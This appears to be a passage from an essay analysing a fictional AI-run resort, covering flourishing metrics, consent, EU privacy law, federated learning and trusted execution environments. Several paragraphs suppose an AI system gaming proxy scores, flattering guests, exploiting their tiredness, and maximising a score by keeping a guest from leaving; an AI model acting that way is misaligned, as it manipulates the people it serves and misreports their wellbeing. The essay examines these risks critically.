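The closest recent proposal is *Positive Alignment* (2026), by Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, whose group includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. They argue that this work has concentrated on preventing harm, much as psychology used to concentrate on mental illness, and that a system can follow every safety rule and still do no one any good. They picture an AI's possible behaviour as a landscape, where safety rules are hills that keep the system out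 of bad valleys, such as manipulation. Between the hills lies a large plain where the system is merely "not-unsafe". They want to add good valleys for it to settle into, and they suspect that a system heading for one would be less likely to slide into flattery. This is a hypothesis, and they present the paper as a research agenda.

Akilah would find a lot to like in this, but her system still needs a score. It could count how often guests attend the evening discussions or how many friends they make, or ask them whether their lives have meaning. All of these are proxies. The system could fill the discussions with guests who don't want to be there, or tell guests so often how much they have grown that they repeat it on the questionnaire. It would also learn slowly, because friendship and growth take months to show, like the benefits of the sailing lesson.

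Using several scores might help. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose measuring flourishing with safeguards against unacceptable losses in any one part of it. Suppose a guest's sense of meaning rises from 6 to 9 while his health falls from 6 to 4. His total is up by a point, so a system that tracked only the total would carry on. With a minimum of 5 for health, it would have to stop. They mean their measure for judging whether AI is doing people lasting good, and they want independent checks on it. They say it should not serve as a universal reward function, the number that an AI learns to maximize. It seems sensible to use Akilah's scores for judging too. If she reviewed them once a season and kept them out of the daily choices, the system would have less chance to learn how to inflate them.

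None of this answers the objection that a nobler goal gives the designer more power over how people live. Viktor can tell whether he enjoyed his dinner, so when Mahdi's system gets it wrong he can say so, and Mahdi has little basis for disagreeing. If Viktor tells Akilah that he dislikes the discussion group, she can reply that growth is uncomfortable and that he will thank her later. She may be right, but a system built on that reply can treat every complaint as a sign that the guest needs more of what he complained about. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that a system with hidden values can push people towards a narrow way of living and call it kindness.

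Their answer is to let people choose the goal. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which someone asks a system to help them live up to their own longer-term aims, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else sets the aims. A guest who wants to drink less could authorise the robot to refuse him a third glass of wine. Another could ask for a robot that just brings what he orders. This answer is good but incomplete. It would be a real improvement on both of the royal siblings, who each choose for everyone, but the system can influence the choice, so a guest who has spent a month with a flattering machine may well choose to keep it.

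Laukkonen and colleagues also want many different standards of flourishing, with oversight spread among many institutions. On Al Saeida, Mahdi, Akilah and others with different ideas could each run part of the island, and guests could compare them. That would at least prevent one person's theory of happiness from being applied to everyone. But if the rivals competed for popularity, they would again be maximizing ratings, and the people in Cheng's experiments preferred the AI that flattered them. Guests would need some other way to compare, such as reports from people who left a year ago.

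The freedom to leave protects guests even when all the measurements are wrong, because a guest can walk out without proving that he is unhappy. In tianpan.co's retelling of Lee and Chen, Viktor has to escape, which suggests that the island did not offer this freedom or did not make it easy to use. The AI's objective can also conflict with this freedom. Suppose Viktor averages 2 points a day on the island and would average 3 at home. If the system counts only the days he spends on Al Saeida, each day he stays adds 2 points and each day away adds none, so it gets the highest total by keeping him there. Mahdi could correct this by counting the days at home as well, but then Viktor's watch and phone would have to keep sending data to the island after he left.

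## Would it require giving up privacy?

Guests on Al Saeida do give up their privacy, because they must hand over all of their data to enter. In PUPUWEB's summary, Viktor soon notices how the system has used his. His favourite music is always playing, his favourite things fill his rooms, and a robot meets his wishes before he mentions them.

### Is Viktor's consent worth much?

Viktor's consent is fairly free in that nobody forces him to agree and he is rich enough to go on holiday somewhere else. The family in "The Golden Elephant", who share their data to get cheaper insurance, would find it much harder to refuse. But Viktor has to decide after he has made the journey, at a low point in his life, and he has to agree to everything at once, so he can't share his taste in music and keep his medical history to himself.

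It is harder to argue that his consent is informed. He knows which data the island collects, but he can't know what the system will infer from it. His sleep and tone of voice might together suggest that he is becoming ill, or that he is lonely and hasn't admitted it to anyone. Even Mahdi couldn't give him a full list of these inferences in advance, because the system finds the patterns only after it has the data.

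Viktor also gives away other people's information. His messages include what his friends wrote to him, and the microphones near him pick up the staff and other guests. If his health records include his genome, they reveal something about his relatives. Lee said on the podcast The Jordan Harbinger Show that nobody can make a genome anonymous, because it identifies one person by definition.

If Viktor later changed his mind, the island could delete his records, but a model already trained on them would keep what it had learned unless the engineers retrained it.

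### Would European law ban the island?

The reviewer for 3M Health Information Systems thinks it would. He writes that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, explicitly bans a system from getting all the data about a person.

The GDPR probably doesn't cover most of what happens on Al Saeida. It applies to organisations outside the EU when they offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there, so it might cover a booking made from Paris but not heartbeat data collected in the Gulf. Qatar has had a data privacy law since 2016. To test the reviewer's claim, suppose that Mahdi opens a second island off Malta, which is in the EU.

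No article of the GDPR bans collecting everything about someone. People may gather all the data they like about themselves, and the law gives them a right to copies of what companies hold about them. But Mahdi would have to justify each kind of data he collected about guests and each use of it.

Mahdi would probably start by asking guests for consent, which is valid under the GDPR only if they give it freely. Consent may not be freely given if a business demands it for data uses that its service doesn't need. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to Meta, which was combining Facebook users' data with data from other websites and apps. The court held that users must be able to refuse unnecessary uses of their data without losing the whole service, and that Meta may have to offer an equivalent version without those uses, if necessary for a reasonable fee. Mahdi would therefore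 probably have to offer a room without sensors, perhaps at a higher price. Guests could also withdraw their consent at any time, as easily as they gave it.

He could reply that he needs the data because personalised happiness is the service he provides. This is a better argument than Meta had, because people can use a social network without personalisation, while without data about its guests the resort would be an ordinary hotel. But he would have to make the argument separately for each kind of data. The kitchen staff need to know about guests' allergies, but it is much less clear why the resort needs ten years of their private messages.

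Two other principles make this harder. Under *purpose limitation*, an organisation must collect data for specific, stated purposes and not reuse it for incompatible ones. European regulators wrote in 2013 that a purpose like "improving users' experience" is usually too vague, and "making guests happy" seems just as vague. Under *data minimisation*, an organisation may use only the data that those purposes require. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case brought by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems, that this principle prevents a social network from using all the personal data it has obtained for targeted advertising, without limits on time or type. Mahdi's plan doesn't involve advertising, but it also sets no limits on which data is used or for how long.

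The GDPR is stricter still about data on health, sex life, religion and a few other subjects. It prohibits using such data unless an exception applies, and needing the data for a contract isn't one. Mahdi would have to get explicit consent. The court ruled in 2022 that data revealing these things indirectly can count too, so a record of what a guest won't eat could become sensitive once the system used it to infer his religion.

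So the reviewer is wrong about the law's wording but nearly right about the outcome. A European island could use a lot of personal data with proper consent, but it couldn't require guests to share all their data as a condition of entry.

### Rules on manipulation and reading emotions

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals more directly with what the island does to its guests. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

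That last condition would let Mahdi do a lot. A system that talked a depressed guest out of seeing a doctor would probably break the law, but one that gradually narrowed a guest's tastes to suit the kitchen probably wouldn't, because significant harm would be hard to show.

The Act also bans AI that infers people's emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The island could therefore use its cameras to read the emotions of its guests, but not to check whether its waiters were cheerful. It would have to tell guests about this under a rule that took effect in August 2026. The system would also count as high-risk, which brings duties such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight.

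Those duties were also due in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay them until December 2027 for systems of this kind. The package would also change the GDPR, but those changes have moved more slowly. The Commission wants to narrow the definition of personal data and make it easier for developers to train AI on personal data without consent. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers to reject the narrower definition. The Commission did not propose dropping the requirement that consent be freely given.

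### Why Lee prefers a technical answer

Lee has long doubted that laws like the GDPR are the right tool. In March 2019, China Daily quoted him as saying that the GDPR was "not a well-rounded design", was slowing AI down and failed to solve the root problem. He added that his venture capital firm, Sinovation Ventures, was looking at technical solutions such as federated learning, so he had a commercial interest in the alternative.

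In his own summary of the book, Lee compares AI to electricity. When people found that electricity could kill, they invented circuit breakers rather than outlawing it. Similarly, he would invest in "privacy computing", which lets AI learn from data without exposing it, rather than prevent companies from using the data. He also wants some regulation.

This reflects a disagreement with the GDPR about how much data to collect. On The Jordan Harbinger Show, Lee imagined training an AI to judge people's credit from everything on their phones. Battery level seems irrelevant, but he guessed that it would be slightly better than useless, so he would include it and let training determine its weight. He would remove only data that seemed really contaminating. Under data minimisation, a lender would have to show that it needed the battery level before collecting it. Lee is probably right that his approach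 often gives better predictions. But the same reasoning justifies putting a microphone in every room on Al Saeida, because it might always pick up something useful.

Lee generally thinks somebody you already trust with your data should hold this much of it. On the podcast, he gave the example of a patient whose genome is stored at Massachusetts General Hospital. An AI could train there and at other hospitals, and only the resulting models would leave. The host, Jordan Harbinger, objected that a hospital might have two people working on computer security, or none. Lee agreed that security has to improve everywhere, but said a phone would be even easier to hack. Yet in his summary of the book, he gives the mobile phone as an example of a computer that users might approve to hold their data.

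The hospital example works because the patient has a reason to trust that hospital with that information. Al Saeida would combine data from the hospital, the phone and the social network, and hardly anyone trusts one institution with all three. On the island, a ruling family would hold all this data, so a guest with a complaint about Mahdi might have to take it to the courts of a country that his relatives govern.

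### Federated learning

*Federated learning* trains a shared model on many devices while the raw data stays on each device. *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, a guide from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), recommends it particularly where sensitive data or legal rules make it impractical to gather everything in one place. *Can Federated Learning Solve AI's Data Privacy Problem?* (2025), an article in a Rutgers law journal, says it is also attractive because AI developers need more data than they can get, and privacy concerns make it harder to give them more. Kolpakov, in *AI transparency without exposure*, adds that limits on sending data across borders and the risk to an organisation's reputation make large datasets hard to pool.

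Suppose the island's model has one adjustable number, which represents how much an evening of live music improves a guest's mood. The number starts at 1, and the island's server sends it to two guests' phones.

The first phone holds records of 100 evenings and finds that 1.2 would fit them best, so it proposes a change of 0.2. The second holds 300 records, finds that 1.5 would fit best, and proposes 0.5. Each phone sends the server its proposed change and the number of records behind it. The server then takes an average, giving more weight to the phone with more records:

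(100 × 0.2 + 300 × 0.5) ÷ 400 = 170 ÷ 400 = 0.425

The shared number becomes 1.425, although neither phone has sent a record of any evening. The server sends out the new number and the process repeats. This time the first phone proposes a change of −0.225 and the second a change of 0.075. After weighting, these cancel out, so the number stays at 1.425. A real model has millions or billions of such numbers and usually needs many rounds.

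The resulting compromise is closer to the second guest because he has more records. To please the first guest, his phone would have to adjust its own copy of the model back towards 1.2. Delighting each guest requires these personal versions, so a detailed picture of each guest will still exist somewhere, even if only on his phone.

The proposed changes can also reveal information about guests. The server sent out 1 and received a proposed increase of 0.2 from the first phone, which shows that this guest cares less for live music than the other one. With larger models, the leak can be much worse. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Ligeng Zhu and colleagues reconstructed training images and text from the updates that a device would send.

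*Secure aggregation* is a partial remedy. Suppose the two phones share a secret random number, 70. The first phone adds it to its weighted contribution of 20 and sends 90. The second subtracts it from its contribution of 150 and sends 80. The total is still 170, but the individual contributions are hidden from the server. This works well when a million phones take part. With only two, either guest can subtract their own contribution from the total and learn the other's, and a handful of guests on an exclusive island would have little more protection. Adding random noise to the updates hides more but makes the model less accurate. A dishonest participant can also send false updates to spoil the shared model, and hiding individual updates makes that harder to detect.

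### Trusted execution environments

Sometimes the data has to leave the phone, for instance because the model is too big to run there. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and as it crosses a network, but a computer normally has to decrypt the data to work on it. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a sealed part of a processor meant to keep data hidden during that work, even from the computer's owner. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* includes in its history of the technology the Secure Enclave that Apple put in the iPhone 5S in 2013.

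The processor encrypts the sealed program's memory with keys that stay inside the chip. Even if Mahdi's engineers owned the machine and controlled all its other software, they would see only scrambled data. The chip can also lock data that the program stores for later, using a key tied to both the chip and the program, so that a different program can't open it.

A guest also needs to know what program is running inside. The check for this is called *attestation*, and Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a think tank, describes it as the process that governs access to the data. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the program, a short code that changes if anybody alters a single character, and signs it with a secret key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The guest's phone checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a version that outside experts have inspected.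 If the fingerprints match, the phone sends the data, encrypted so that only the sealed program can read it. If Mahdi has secretly added a line that copies everything to his own computer, the fingerprints differ and the phone sends nothing.

Google began using a system of this kind, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It lets Pixel 10 phones send personal data to large AI models in Google's data centres, which process it in a sealed environment that Google says even its own staff can't look into. One feature that uses it, Magic Cue, offers people information and suggestions before they ask, based on things like their messages and email. The robot in the story anticipates Viktor's wishes, and Magic Cue does something similar in a much more limited way.

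The Confidential Computing Consortium (2025), an industry group that promotes TEEs, argues that they help companies comply with the GDPR, including its principle of data minimisation. The claim about compliance is reasonable, because the law requires good security. The claim about data minimisation is less convincing, because a TEE limits who sees the data, but Mahdi could still put data about every part of a guest's life into it.

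Attackers have also broken TEEs before, by inferring secrets from side effects such as timing and patterns of memory use. OpenMined thinks that finding past flaws helped the technology mature and win trust. But in October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD server processors. The processors use some of these keys to prove which program is running, so an attacker could fake the proof. The attack requires physical access to the machine, and Intel and AMD do not design these products to withstand physical attacks. That may be a reasonable limit for a guarded data centre whose owner has a reputation to protect, but on Al Saeida the guests need protection from Mahdi, who has physical access to the machines.

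### What a private system could still do

Suppose all of this works perfectly, so that Viktor's records never leave his phone or a sealed processor, and no hacker, advertiser or member of the royal family ever reads them. The program that chooses his evenings still needs data on what he is like to do its job. It can learn from that data that he agrees to almost anything when he is tired, and make its suggestions then.

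The *TechSonar Report 2025-2026* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), lists six trends, including AI companions and confidential computing, the general name for work with TEEs. The two could easily be combined. A companion app running in a TEE could keep its user's secrets from everyone else and still use them to keep him talking.

Lee's circuit breaker analogy therefore fits only part of the problem. A circuit breaker cuts the current when too much flows or when it flows where it shouldn't. Privacy computing similarly deals with data that reaches the wrong people, but manipulation on the island would come from the system Viktor had agreed to share his data with.

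Attestation might help a little with this. If the island published its program, guests could check that its written objective was the one they had agreed to, such as one that also counted how they felt after going home. They would learn less about how the system would pursue that objective, because a trained model's behaviour depends on millions of numbers that even experts struggle to interpret. Somebody would also still have to choose the objective. Guests could refuse to share anything until they had a say in it, but they would have to do so before they travelled and probably as a group. This would not have helped Viktor, who was alone and had already arrived.
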